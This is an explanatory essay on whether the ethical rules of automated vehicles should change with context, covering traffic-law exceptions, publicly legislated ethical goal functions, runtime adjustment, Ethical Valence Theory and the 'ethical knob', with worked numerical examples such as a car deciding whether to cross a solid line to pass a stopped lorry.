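# Adaptive ethics in automated transport: whether vehicles' ethical rules should change with context

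## What it means to change a vehicle's ethical rules

Some of the instructions that automated vehicles follow determine how much risk, delay and inconvenience each person on the road bears. Adaptive ethics is the view that these instructions should be open to change with place, time or situation. Some supporters want governments to revise public rules as evidence comes in, while others want the vehicle to adjust its own priorities while it operates. Opponents hold that certain principles should stay fixed in all circumstances. A middle position ranks the rules in layers and allows discretion only in the lower ones.

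An ordinary case shows what the disagreement is about. A driverless car with one passenger comes up behind a lorry that has stopped to unload on a two-lane road. The car can get past only by crossing the solid centre line into the oncoming lane, and the road bends out of sight some way ahead. If the car waits, it delays its passenger and the people queuing behind, one of whom may lose patience and pull out around both vehicles. If it goes, they all save time, but anyone coming round the bend, perhaps a cyclist, bears a small risk they did not choose.

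No version of the software avoids this. A programmer who gives no thought to ethics and writes only "do not cross solid lines" has still decided that people behind the lorry will wait so that people coming the other way are safer. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argues that any activity that shifts risk from one person to another is an ethical matter. The paper uses a near-identical example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch has fallen across the lane. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, but a car that strictly follows the law waits until somebody clears it. Waiting there also carries risk. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite a later comparison by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in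 part because of where and when they stopped at intersections.

An ethical rule is any instruction, weight or limit that determines how a vehicle balances one person's safety or interests against another's, or against the law. This definition includes many settings that an engineer would call tuning parameters.

### The vehicle and its limits

The automated driving system decides what to do behind the lorry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), expressly includes deciding whether to overtake in the task.

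A system does this only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain areas, weather, times of day or types of road. A maker could settle the lorry question through its choice of domain, by keeping its cars off every road where they might need to cross a solid line, but the cars then couldn't serve people who wanted a ride along those roads.

When a system cannot or should not carry on, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the design domain as typical reasons. Waiting behind the lorry is different, since the car can still finish its trip. If the system ends the trip, the car may stop where it is. A proposal for UN guidance,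 summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes stopping in lane among the possible end states, along with stopping on the hard shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. Stopping when in doubt is also an ethical rule, since a car that halts in lane behind the lorry leaves everyone else with two obstacles to pass.

### Rules, standards, principles and exceptions

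Traffic law already contains several kinds of norm, and they change in different ways.

A rule, such as "Do not exceed 30", specifies the conduct and leaves little to judgment. Reed and colleagues explain that breaking a speed limit may be a strict liability offence, so a court needs proof only of the car's speed and location, not of the driver's intentions.

A standard describes a quality of conduct and leaves somebody to work out what it demands on the day. "Drive with due care" is a standard. British law asks whether the driving fell below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, taking account of the circumstances that the driver knew about or ought to have known about. A car doing exactly 30 in a cloudburst obeys the speed limit and may still fail this test. Regulators have carried the idea over to machines. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations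 for fully automated driving, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) they require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. (Not all of this is settled law: the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the draft regulation on automated driving systems before it counts as adopted.)

A principle gives a reason for acting but does not specify the action. "Protect people before saving time" is relevant to the lorry, to speed in the rain and to where to pull over, but does not by itself settle any of these decisions. Principles can also conflict, and then someone has to weigh or rank them. Defenders of fixed principles want to exempt some principles from this weighing, so that neither the vehicle, its maker nor its user may alter or outweigh them.

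An exception specifies the circumstances in which a rule does not apply. British law exempts emergency vehicles from speed limits when they are on emergency business. Driving on a footpath is an offence, but drivers have a defence if they prove they did it to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". That phrase is a standard inside an exception. Reed and colleagues report that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found very little case law on what it covers.

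Britain has a written exception for the lorry. Rule 165 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, forbids overtaking across double white lines when the nearer one is solid, and refers to rule 129 for the exceptions (*Using the road 159 to 203*). Rule 129 allows a driver to cross if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less (*Lines and lane markings on the road*). A driver may therefore cross to pass a parked lorry, but not to overtake an ordinary lorry moving at 5 mph.

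### Four things "adaptive" can mean

A car can behave differently from one day to the next without any change to its rules. Suppose it is instructed never to cross a solid line. On Monday a lorry fills the lane, so the car waits. On Tuesday the lorry has pulled half on to the verge, leaving enough room to pass within the lane, so the car drives past. This is the application of an unchanged rule to new facts. Any vehicle must be able to do this to drive at all, and people who want fixed principles don't object to it.

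A car given rule 129 in full waits until the road is clear and then crosses the line. It is still applying the rule, because the people who wrote the law foresaw this case and included an exception for it. But the wording is hard for a computer to apply. Goodall pointed out in 2014 that a computer would need usable definitions of terms such as "obstruction" and "safe", and that its perception is never completely certain. Systems that learn from examples may now recognise an obstruction without a definition, but somebody must still decide how far ahead the car has to see, and how sure it has to be, before the road counts as clear.

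That setting is a threshold, and changing it is a third kind of adaptation. Suppose the maker finds that its cars wait behind lorries far longer than human drivers do, and updates the software so that they pass with a shorter stretch of empty road ahead. The law has not changed, but the same car in the same spot, with the same cyclist just beyond the bend, now passes the lorry when last month it would have waited. This is revision, because the car treats the same situation differently. The change saves some time for people behind the lorry and puts some risk on people coming the other way, yet it is easy to mistake for routine tuning.

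Replacing a principle is a deeper change because it alters which facts count as reasons. The car's designers might begin with the principle that nobody should face a noticeable extra risk merely to save other people time. The length of the queue behind the lorry would then have no bearing on whether to cross. If the designers switched to adding up the benefits and harms to everyone on the road, the queue would matter, and a long enough one could justify a risk to the cyclist. The designers would also have to review every threshold and exception that rested on the old principle.

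The difference between applying a rule and revising it is not always obvious. A rule that requires a longer view of the road in rain does, in a sense, change a threshold, but someone wrote that change in advance. A workable test is whether a person who had read the rules before the trip, and then received a full description of the road, could work out what the car would do. They could with the rain rule, so the car is applying the rule, not revising it.

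Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose that designers stop specifying ethical behaviour directly and instead specify how a system acquires, represents and updates people's ethical preferences while it runs. Such a system is hard to classify under the test. It is more accurate to call its updating runtime adjustment, a change in ethical weights or priorities that the system makes during operation, than to say that it only ever applies an unchanging rule about updating. A person who had read that rule could not predict the system's behaviour without also knowing whose preferences it had collected since and how it had interpreted them.

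### Who makes the change, and when

These changes can also differ in who makes them (a legislature, the manufacturer, the user or the vehicle itself) and in when they happen (at the design stage, in a software release or during a journey).

Reed and colleagues propose that legislators enact an ethical goal function, a formula that scores possible actions by what matters morally, and update it as experience accumulates. They warn that if legislators do not provide one, manufacturers will decide by default and behaviour may differ from brand to brand. Under their scheme, a car would also switch from one country's function to another's when it crosses a border, so its priorities would change mid-journey even though the car does not set them itself.

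Users could also change the rules. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" in 2017 that would let an occupant choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. Reed and colleagues reject the idea. If the car behind the lorry were set to egoistic, it would presumably hold back more readily for an oncoming van, which could injure its passenger, than for a cyclist, who probably could not.

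Autili and colleagues leave much more to the machine. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment and balances the quality of its data against privacy and disturbance to wildlife, partly according to the season and the feelings of people nearby. It can adapt only within aviation safety rules. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) suggest a far more modest version in their *AI4People* guidelines, in which cars could learn from aggregated traffic data how quickly people take back control and adjust the handover accordingly, while respecting a safe minimum time.

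A vehicle can apply ethical rules during a journey without changing them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that keeps a system's behaviour within social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules as it operates. Checking behaviour against existing rules is a different task from rewriting them, even if both happen at the same time.

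These distinctions matter because an objection to one combination often doesn't apply to another. Reed and colleagues oppose the ethical knob partly because an occupant's egoistic setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. That is a serious objection to letting users change the weights, but it doesn't apply to a parliament changing them for every car. The complaint that nobody elected the manufacturer applies to an unannounced change of threshold in a software release, but not to rule 129. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade a cyclist's safety for the convenience of drivers in a queue has a reason to oppose the new principle, but may accept a better estimate of when the road is clear.

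Arguments for changing the rules are just as narrow. The example of the fallen branch shows that a flat prohibition can produce silly results. That supports writing an exception into the rule, but it gives very little support to letting a car revise its own priorities while driving.

### Where the idea comes from

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines moral behaviour, and the phrase dates from a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Goodall's chapter applied that work to road vehicles and reviewed some early programs. One, called Jeremy, scored an action by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of its effects, all of which the user had to estimate. Another, called the Metric of Evil and funded by the US Army, summed the evil in each consequence of a battlefield action, and its developers adjusted the weights until the output matched the judgments of a panel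 of experts. Changing weights is therefore not new in machine ethics, but in the Metric of Evil it was people who changed them, to calibrate the model against test cases.

Later writers do not agree on what "adaptive ethics" means. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, use several decision rules so that one computational approach can accommodate different moral positions. Reed and colleagues mean public revision over time, and Autili and colleagues mean a system that reconsiders ethical preferences as it runs. Gros (2024) uses "adaptability" mainly for a driving system's capacity to cope with situations absent from its training, such as an unexpected road closure, which need not involve changing any ethical rule.

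## The case for public rules revised over time

Reed and colleagues want legislators to decide how a car weighs the cyclist beyond the bend against the queue behind the lorry, and to revisit the decision as evidence comes in. Their argument begins with how much traffic law leaves to human judgment. Drivers work out what due care requires in fog, and police and prosecutors choose which lapses to pursue. Most small breaches go unseen, and an officer who sees one may only give a warning. An automated vehicle logs its own speed, position and braking, so every breach is on record. If prosecutors could charge every excess of 1 mph, a speed limit that nobody enforces to the letter would become stricter in practice.

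Reed and colleagues think new rules for automated vehicles could never fully capture the missing judgment, because weather, traffic and road layout combine in more ways than anyone can foresee. They also see three obstacles to having a system learn good driving from examples. Collisions are rare, so the training data contain few of the cases that matter most. A system can copy good decisions without learning the reasons for them, which it would need in a new situation. And a manufacturer that has to explain a crash in court could point only to a pattern in the data, not to a justification.

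Parts of this argument are dated. AI systems now handle unfamiliar problems and explain their answers far better than they did in 2021, so it would be hard to defend a flat claim that a machine cannot apply a moral principle to a new case. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a car could explain perfectly well that it passed the lorry because eleven people were waiting behind it, the explanation wouldn't show that anyone with the authority to put the cyclist at risk had agreed that this was a good enough reason.

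If no list of rules is complete and learning from examples provides no authority, somebody has to define good and bad driving in a form a machine can use. Reed and colleagues give this job to elected legislators, who already make the rules of the road.

### Speeding and mounting the kerb

Reed and colleagues looked at two simple offences, speeding and driving on to the pavement, to find out whether ordinary rules might be enough. The Law Commission had asked about both in a consultation that drew 178 responses from manufacturers, police forces, charities, law firms, private individuals and others.

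Some respondents would never let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit. They argued that limits reflect reaction times and the energy of an impact, and that any official tolerance would soon become the real limit. Today's tolerances exist partly because speedometers used to be inaccurate and human attention wanders, and neither reason applies to a computer. On this view, if a manoeuvre needs excess speed, the car should not start it, or should abandon it.

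Others could imagine exceptions to the speed limit, although nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit or to speed because a passenger asked. A car might speed up to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, or slow down gradually into a lower limit instead of braking hard. Some would let it keep pace with surrounding traffic so that frustrated drivers behind it do not attempt a dangerous overtake. One proposal limited any speeding to five or ten seconds.

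The Commission considered three situations in which a vehicle might mount the kerb. A majority accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, even though human drivers should avoid this under the Highway Code. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority opposed it in every situation because children, older people and disabled people might not be able to get out of the way. Many ruled out mounting the kerb at speed, since the impact or a burst tyre could send the car out of control. Some wanted a human to take over for the manoeuvre, and the motor industry's trade body, the SMMT, suggested redesigning the road instead.

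These responses show that informed people disagree about simple cases, though they do not measure public opinion, because people and organisations chose whether to reply. Reed and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that rules are inadequate, but it is equally a problem for anyone writing a formula. A legislature could adopt the ten-second limit over objections, as it adopts most laws. The kerb case better supports the point about completeness, because Parliament has already written an exception for emergencies and a car would still have to work out whether it was facing one.

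### How an ethical goal function would work

A car with an ethical goal function takes whichever available action scores best. To choose a speed, it would compare the scores of several speeds, taking account of collision risk, the weather, the state of the road and the vehicle, and what other road users are doing. It could assess moving onto the pavement in the same way.

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give the simplest form of such a function:

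U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, such as the one an action would lead to. Each Aᵢ is an attribute of that state, such as physical harm or delay. The function uᵢ converts the amount of the attribute into a score, and the weight wᵢ determines how much that score counts towards the total. The moral disputes are about which attributes to include, how to score them and how much weight to give each.

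Reed and colleagues considered using the function only in exceptional or high-risk situations. Somebody would then have to define in advance when such a situation begins, which is hard to do for unforeseen cases. A function that runs all the time doesn't need that definition.

An international body, such as the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, would design the common framework, and each country would set its own values. In Britain, the Department for Transport could set them, with the minister answerable to voters for the level of risk. Before that, researchers would develop candidate functions and run them in simulation, where the public could see how the cars behave, even in rare events. Public consultation would follow, and then legislation.

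Once cars are using the function, legislators can revise it based on how the cars behave on the road. If people will not accept that behavior, legislators can adjust the weights or withdraw permission to operate, and developers then update the vehicles. The function changes through this public process rather than through changes the car makes itself.

For cars to switch functions at a border, countries would need a common format and a secure way to deliver updates. Passengers could not edit the function, because an owner who gave delay more weight would overrule the legislature and leave strangers worse off. A car could still adapt to its occupant's condition or tastes, but only within the function's limits.

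Reed and colleagues also want manufacturers to be able to offer sportier or more comfortable cars, but it is unclear how much room there would be for this. If a car must always take the action with the best score, two brands with the same function and similar sensors should drive alike. For them to differ, the function would have to rate many actions as equally good, or cars would have to be allowed to take any action that meets a minimum score. Reed and colleagues leave the question of how much variation to allow to further research.

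### The lorry in numbers

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows what legislators would be deciding. The numbers are penalties, so the car chooses the option with the lower total.

Suppose waiting behind the lorry causes 4 units of delay and 2 units of risk, from cars hitting the back of the queue and impatient drivers pulling out. Crossing the line causes 0.2 units of delay and 4 units of risk, mostly to people coming round the bend. Let w be the weight on delay, so that at w = 0.5 a unit of delay is half as bad as a unit of risk.

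- Cost of waiting = 2 + 4w
- Cost of crossing = 4 + 0.2w

At w = 0.5, waiting has a penalty of 4.0 and crossing has a penalty of 4.1, so the car waits. At w = 0.6, the penalties are 4.4 for waiting and 4.12 for crossing, so it crosses. The car's choice switches where the two penalties are equal, at w = 2 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.53.

Crossing is just as risky at the higher setting, but the legislature has decided that other people's time justifies more risk to the cyclist. If crossing on a straighter road carried 3 units of risk, its total would be 3.1 at w = 0.5, and the car would cross under the existing rule. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 revises the rule and would change what cars do at every obstruction where the two totals are close.

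The sum can also include a penalty for breaking the law. In a country without an exception like the one in Britain's rule 129, the legislature might add 1 unit for the breach, and the car would then wait unless w exceeded about 0.79.

Setting w to zero may look responsible, but the weight has to be above zero because a function that ignores time does not reward a car for making progress. Gros and colleagues observe that if arriving in reasonable time did not matter, people could walk or cycle everywhere. When Reed and colleagues presented their view at a conference in 2021, everyone in the audience agreed in an online poll that AI should put safety above comfort and travel time. That principle does not settle how far above zero a legislator should set w.

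### Augmented utilitarianism and the impossibility theorems

The proposal rests on augmented utilitarianism, a framework that Aliman and Kester (2019) devised in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* for systems far more powerful than cars. They worried that a machine might achieve its stated goal in a way nobody intended. A machine told to make all people happy, for example, might kill everyone, since nobody unhappy would remain. A better definition of happiness would not solve this, because "make everyone flourish" permits the same result. Aliman and Kester argue that the people who write such goals score the final outcome as if from outside and leave out their own horror at how the machine would get there.

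Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome. An augmented function can also include who acts, what they do, and how the people judging the case experience it. Suppose a car could injure either of two pedestrians equally badly, and one of them had caused the danger by walking out against a red light. The function may include that pedestrian's responsibility and whether the car's manoeuvre is lawful.

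Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative, meaning that it does not prescribe values. Society fills those in and may later replace even the final goal. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the functions as models of human ethical intuitions, to be validated in a feedback loop. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about a future they have not experienced, so Aliman and Kester suggest letting them try it in virtual reality first. The label "non-normative" is a little misleading, though, because somebody still has to make moral decisions about whose reactions count, how to combine them, and whether the majority's reactions should govern the risks everyone else bears.

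Reed and colleagues claim that augmented functions escape certain impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy several conditions at once, even though each looks reasonable. Eckersley (2019) applied these theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*.

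One version starts with a population H, whose members all have equally superb lives, and assumes that H is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living. Making everyone in H slightly better off and adding a great many people whose lives are barely worth living should not make things worse. If the added group is large enough, sharing welfare out equally, at a level just above theirs, should not make things worse either. Raising everyone a little then makes things better. The result is a vast population of people whose lives are still barely worth living, but these steps imply that it is better than H, which contradicts the starting assumption.

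Aliman and Kester reply that people always rank outcomes from their own current situation. Members of a small, flourishing population may find it repugnant to become a vast, barely contented one, while members of the vast population may find the reverse just as repugnant, because it could involve most of them dying. On this view, value depends on how the people judging see the change, and not on the outcome alone.

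This blocks the proof as stated, which needs a single ranking of outcomes, but it only partly avoids the conflict. When a machine acts, the starting point and the judges are fixed, and the function gives every option a number, so the options form a single ranking. If the judges hold all the conflicting intuitions at once, the function has to override at least one of them. Eckersley makes a similar point about systems that learn their objectives from people, where the conflict persists as long as they end up with a complete ranking.

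Eckersley's own remedy is to allow rankings with gaps, in which some pairs of options cannot be compared. He proves that this leaves at least two of the conflicting conditions partly unsatisfied. A weighted sum has no such gaps, and they would not help much on the road. His suggestions for a machine that reaches a gap include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, but a car that does nothing behind the lorry has in effect chosen to wait.

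The claim to avoid the theorems is therefore too strong, but the case for public goal functions doesn't depend on it, because a car passing a lorry isn't choosing how many people will ever live. Eckersley thinks crash dilemmas have had too much attention and that the trade-off between time saved and accident risk is a more fruitful question. But he expects similar conflicts wherever objectives such as welfare, freedom and fairness compete, which is a better reason to be cautious about any formula that adds them together.

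### Asking people what should count

In 2024, Gros proposed a method for collecting values from society but had not yet reported an experiment. Researchers would list attributes, ask people to rate them in high-risk and low-risk scenes and add any that were missing, and then pass the results to regulators, who would check them against the law. Supporters of the framework ran the experiments that followed. Leon Kester, who helped devise augmented utilitarianism, and Marieke Martens co-authored both these studies and the 2021 proposal.

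Gros and colleagues, whose study supplied the formula above, recruited 100 people aged 18 to 34 on campus. They adapted 11 attributes, such as a pedestrian's age or profession, from the medical ethics of rationing scarce treatment, and built a critical and a non-critical scenario around each. In one critical scenario, an empty car's brakes fail as a cashier and a lawyer use a crossing. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was to what the car should do, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The table shows the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of scenario had no effect on the ratings.

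| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 | below 0.001 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 | below 0.001 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 | 0.141 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 | 0.282 |
| Fair innings (a claim to a full lifespan) | 3.08 | 2.59 | 0.028 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.001 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 | 0.071 |
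| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 | below 0.001 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 | 0.029 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 | 0.219 |

The researchers single out four attributes whose relevance varied with how critical the situation was: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and preserving the car. The p-values for fair innings and arrival time are also below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but a stricter threshold is sensible with ten comparisons. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

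Gros and colleagues infer that the weights may have to change with the situation, and suggest a separate function for critical situations. But the ratings are also consistent with fixed weights. In a weighted sum, physical harm contributes less to the total when it is unlikely, even if its weight stays the same. A dented wing may be just as bad in a critical situation as in any other, and still seem irrelevant when a life is at stake. To find out whether the weights change or only the stakes do, researchers have to make people trade one attribute against another.

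Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, estimated such preferences from the choices of 89 Dutch university students. Each student made 24 choices between two actions by the car and a status quo option. The outcomes varied in physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. The researchers used a standard statistical model to find the weights on these factors that best accounted for the choices. The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with about a third for random guessing among three options. The weights therefore have some predictive value, but the model still got more than a third of the choices wrong.

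The design also limits what a legislator could do with the result. The researchers never asked people to choose between a minor injury and a severe one, because they expected people to avoid the severe injury whatever else was at stake. Delay was not one of the six attributes. The group's first goal function estimated from people's choices therefore contains no w, and could not be used to decide what a car should do behind the lorry.

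How researchers present a scene also matters. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared schematic drawings with 3D animations. People who saw the animations gave more priority to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. The animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth, detail and movement, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. The result is still a problem for public consultations, because an official who chooses the format may also influence how people weigh these factors. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral dissertation published in January, continues the work of putting augmented utilitarianism into practice.

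The evidence closest to the lorry case comes from Britain. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey about a self-driving bus, which measured agreement from 0 to 10. Respondents tended to agree that the bus should not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph, with an average of 7.68. Rule 129 would forbid crossing the lines in this case because the cyclist is going faster than 10 mph. Respondents agreed almost as strongly, at 7.32, that the bus should cross the lines to avoid a pedestrian. Agreement that a late bus might take more risks to catch up averaged only 3.39.

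These answers suggest that respondents gave little weight to delay and were willing to break rules for safety. But most respondents came through Facebook, and the 15 people who attended the accompanying workshops leaned towards obeying the rules at all times, though one of them recalled a bus that had got through a blocked junction only because its driver edged out. On some questions, the average is not very informative. Asked whether the bus should protect its passengers first in an unavoidable collision, even at the expense of others, respondents averaged 5.23, with a quarter at the exact midpoint and sizeable groups at both ends of the scale.

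### Value choices hidden in numbers

A weight of 0.6 does not look like a moral position, so voters who would object to a law saying that drivers' time justifies more danger to cyclists may never notice the same policy when it is made by changing the weight's first decimal place. The total also does not show how the risk is distributed. In the lorry example, the car would act the same way whether the 4 units of risk fell entirely on one cyclist or were spread over a hundred motorists.

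Reed and colleagues reply that if legislators don't make these choices, manufacturers will make them by default. An enacted function at least gives people something to inspect and vote about. Reed and colleagues add that the developers they spoke to would prefer clear guidance to making these decisions themselves.

This is a convincing argument against leaving the matter to manufacturers, but a weaker one for choosing a public formula over a public rule in words. A rule requiring cars to wait unless they could detect 150 metres of empty road would also bind every manufacturer, and a cyclist could read it and know what to expect. The formula has the advantage in cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but few people can tell from its weights what a car will do.

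Reed and colleagues say that regulators would not necessarily have to understand AI or utility functions. That makes the scheme easier to run, but it weakens the minister's accountability, which is supposed to give the function its legitimacy. A minister who cannot tell how moving w from 0.5 to 0.6 will change a car's behaviour on a bend is approving somebody else's decision. The simulations that Reed and colleagues want to run before enactment could help if, with every revision, the government had to publish a list of the ordinary situations in which cars would behave differently and of the people who would bear the added risk.

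## The case for adjustment while the vehicle is operating

A legislature can revise a public goal function as often as it likes, but between revisions every car on the road has the same one. Supporters of runtime adjustment think this is too rigid, because the people around a car and what they care about change from one street to the next.

Autili and colleagues give the most general version of this view. They treat people's ethical preferences as runtime requirements, to be revised while the system is running, but would keep regulation and ethical analysis at the design stage. The system would adjust its priorities only within limits it cannot change.

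They describe those limits using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers the non-negotiable requirements of law, regulation and safety. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain once a system has met those requirements, where several courses of action may be defensible. For their environmental drone, aviation safety rules belong to hard ethics, while the balance between data, wildlife and privacy belongs to soft ethics.

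### The drone's loop

Self-adaptive systems are programs that change their own behaviour as conditions change. Many repeat a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose a drone's usual route crosses a field where a village is holding a fair. While monitoring, the drone detects a crowd that was not there last week. It analyses the scene and finds that a low pass would record hundreds of faces, so data quality now conflicts with privacy. It then plans by comparing a higher pass, which would give coarser images, with a return visit the next day. It executes one of these plans, and the loop starts again.

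Engineers already use such loops for technical goals. Autili and colleagues would let the standard for a good plan change too, because the drone may come to bother the villagers more or less than it did at first. They also describe what they call ethical uncertainty. Even if everyone agrees on the words "respect residents' privacy", there is no single correct interpretation of what those words require of a drone above a fair, and better sensors would not provide one.

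Autili and colleagues propose that the system negotiate a trade-off acceptable to the operator, the residents and others affected, without converting privacy and wildlife into a single score. Existing automated negotiation deals mostly with prices, so researchers would have to extend it a long way. Autili and colleagues recognise that it matters ethically who takes part and who speaks for people who can't. They also ask how a system could learn from feedback without letting anyone manipulate it. For instance, an operator who wanted sharper images could send in many messages from contented residents.

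All of this is a research agenda. Autili and colleagues say they offer no concrete solution, and they leave implementation, simulation and case studies to future work. No results yet show that a drone could do any of this well.

The drone is also a favourable example because it can delay a flight, and the residents stay in one place long enough for someone to ask them. A car behind a stopped lorry has only seconds to decide whether to cross the line. The person with most to lose if it does may be a cyclist who has not yet come into view, so nobody can negotiate with them.

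The line between hard and soft ethics is also harder to draw on the road. If safety belongs to hard ethics, the vehicle may not add any risk to the cyclist to save time for the queue. But time has to carry some weight, so somebody must decide how much risk breaches hard ethics and how much falls within soft ethics, which is most of what people disagree about.

### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more developed mechanism, called Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone on or near the road has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much importance society attaches to sparing someone like them. One sample ranking, from highest to lowest, is young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers,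 adult pedestrians and adult passengers.

A moral profile is the decision rule that combines claims and valences. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless that would risk severely injuring its own passengers. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless that would risk severely injuring someone with a higher valence. In this version of the theory, the profile matters only in a dilemma, when every available action would endanger somebody or break traffic law.

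Evans and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying the change in a person's speed during the collision by a factor for their vulnerability. They count a collision as severe if the change in speed exceeds 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 for people in a head-on crash. Because a manoeuvre may go wrong, they usually assume an 80% chance that the car follows its intended path and a 10% chance that it follows each neighbouring path.

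In one simulation, a car with three people aboard had no way to avoid a crash. It could swerve left into another car, go straight on into a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall.

| Moral profile | At 15 m/s (54 km/h) | At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 54 km/h, the altruistic profile no longer protects the pedestrian, because hitting the wall or the other car would severely injure the passengers. The egoistic profile no longer protects the passengers, because hitting the pedestrian would also cause severe injury. At half that speed, hitting the wall or the pedestrian would not reach the threshold for severe injury, so the altruistic profile protects the pedestrian and the egoistic profile protects the passengers. An owner who chose "altruism"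 by its name would probably be appalled that the car did not protect the pedestrian at the higher speed.

The car applies the same rule throughout, although its ethics seem to change with its speed. Anyone who knew the profile, the ranking and the thresholds could have worked out all four results beforehand. People, not the car, choose the profile, and the theory is adaptive mainly because they can replace a profile or ranking without redesigning the rest.

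In the 2023 version, Evans and colleagues extended valences to ordinary driving. The penalty for getting close to a person depends on the weight of that person's claim, so a car would slow down or leave more room for someone with a strong claim. They also offered several decision rules for dilemmas. A contractarian rule minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that everyone else stays below a danger threshold, and it forbids the car to break traffic law or endanger bystanders. A utilitarian rule minimises the weighted total of harm. An egalitarian rule adds a penalty for unequal harm. Evans and colleagues want people to keep reviewing the profiles and valences as public opinion and the law change. They argue that the car itself does not make ethical decisions, because algorithms do not understand what values mean. That claim is contestable, but people would have to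 choose among these rules even if it were false.

The valences are the weakest part. The 2020 ranking depends on age, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rules out distinctions by age, gender or physical constitution, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulation also gave the car perfect knowledge of where everyone was. On a real road, the car would have to estimate injuries without knowing how people were sitting or how strong the other vehicle was.

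### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, let the occupant choose the car's ethical profile. The altruistic setting sacrifices the passenger to save others, the impartial setting weighs all lives equally and minimises deaths, and the egoistic setting saves the passenger. A parent might turn the knob towards egoistic with a child on board and turn it back after dropping the child off.

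Part of the case is commercial. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use one. If manufacturers chose the rules, they would be under pressure to favour the passenger, who is the customer.

The other part is legal. A driver who kills someone to save their own life may have a defence of necessity. A programmer, who is in no danger, might in some legal systems have no such defence for writing the same choice into a car. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence could apply again if the person at risk makes the choice.

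They also describe a knob with continuous settings. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets the remainder. Suppose the passenger chooses 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian.

- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Going straight on: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The car chooses the option with the lower score, so it goes straight on. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for going straight, and the car would swerve. A fairly mild preference for oneself therefore raises the chance of a death from 50% to 70%.

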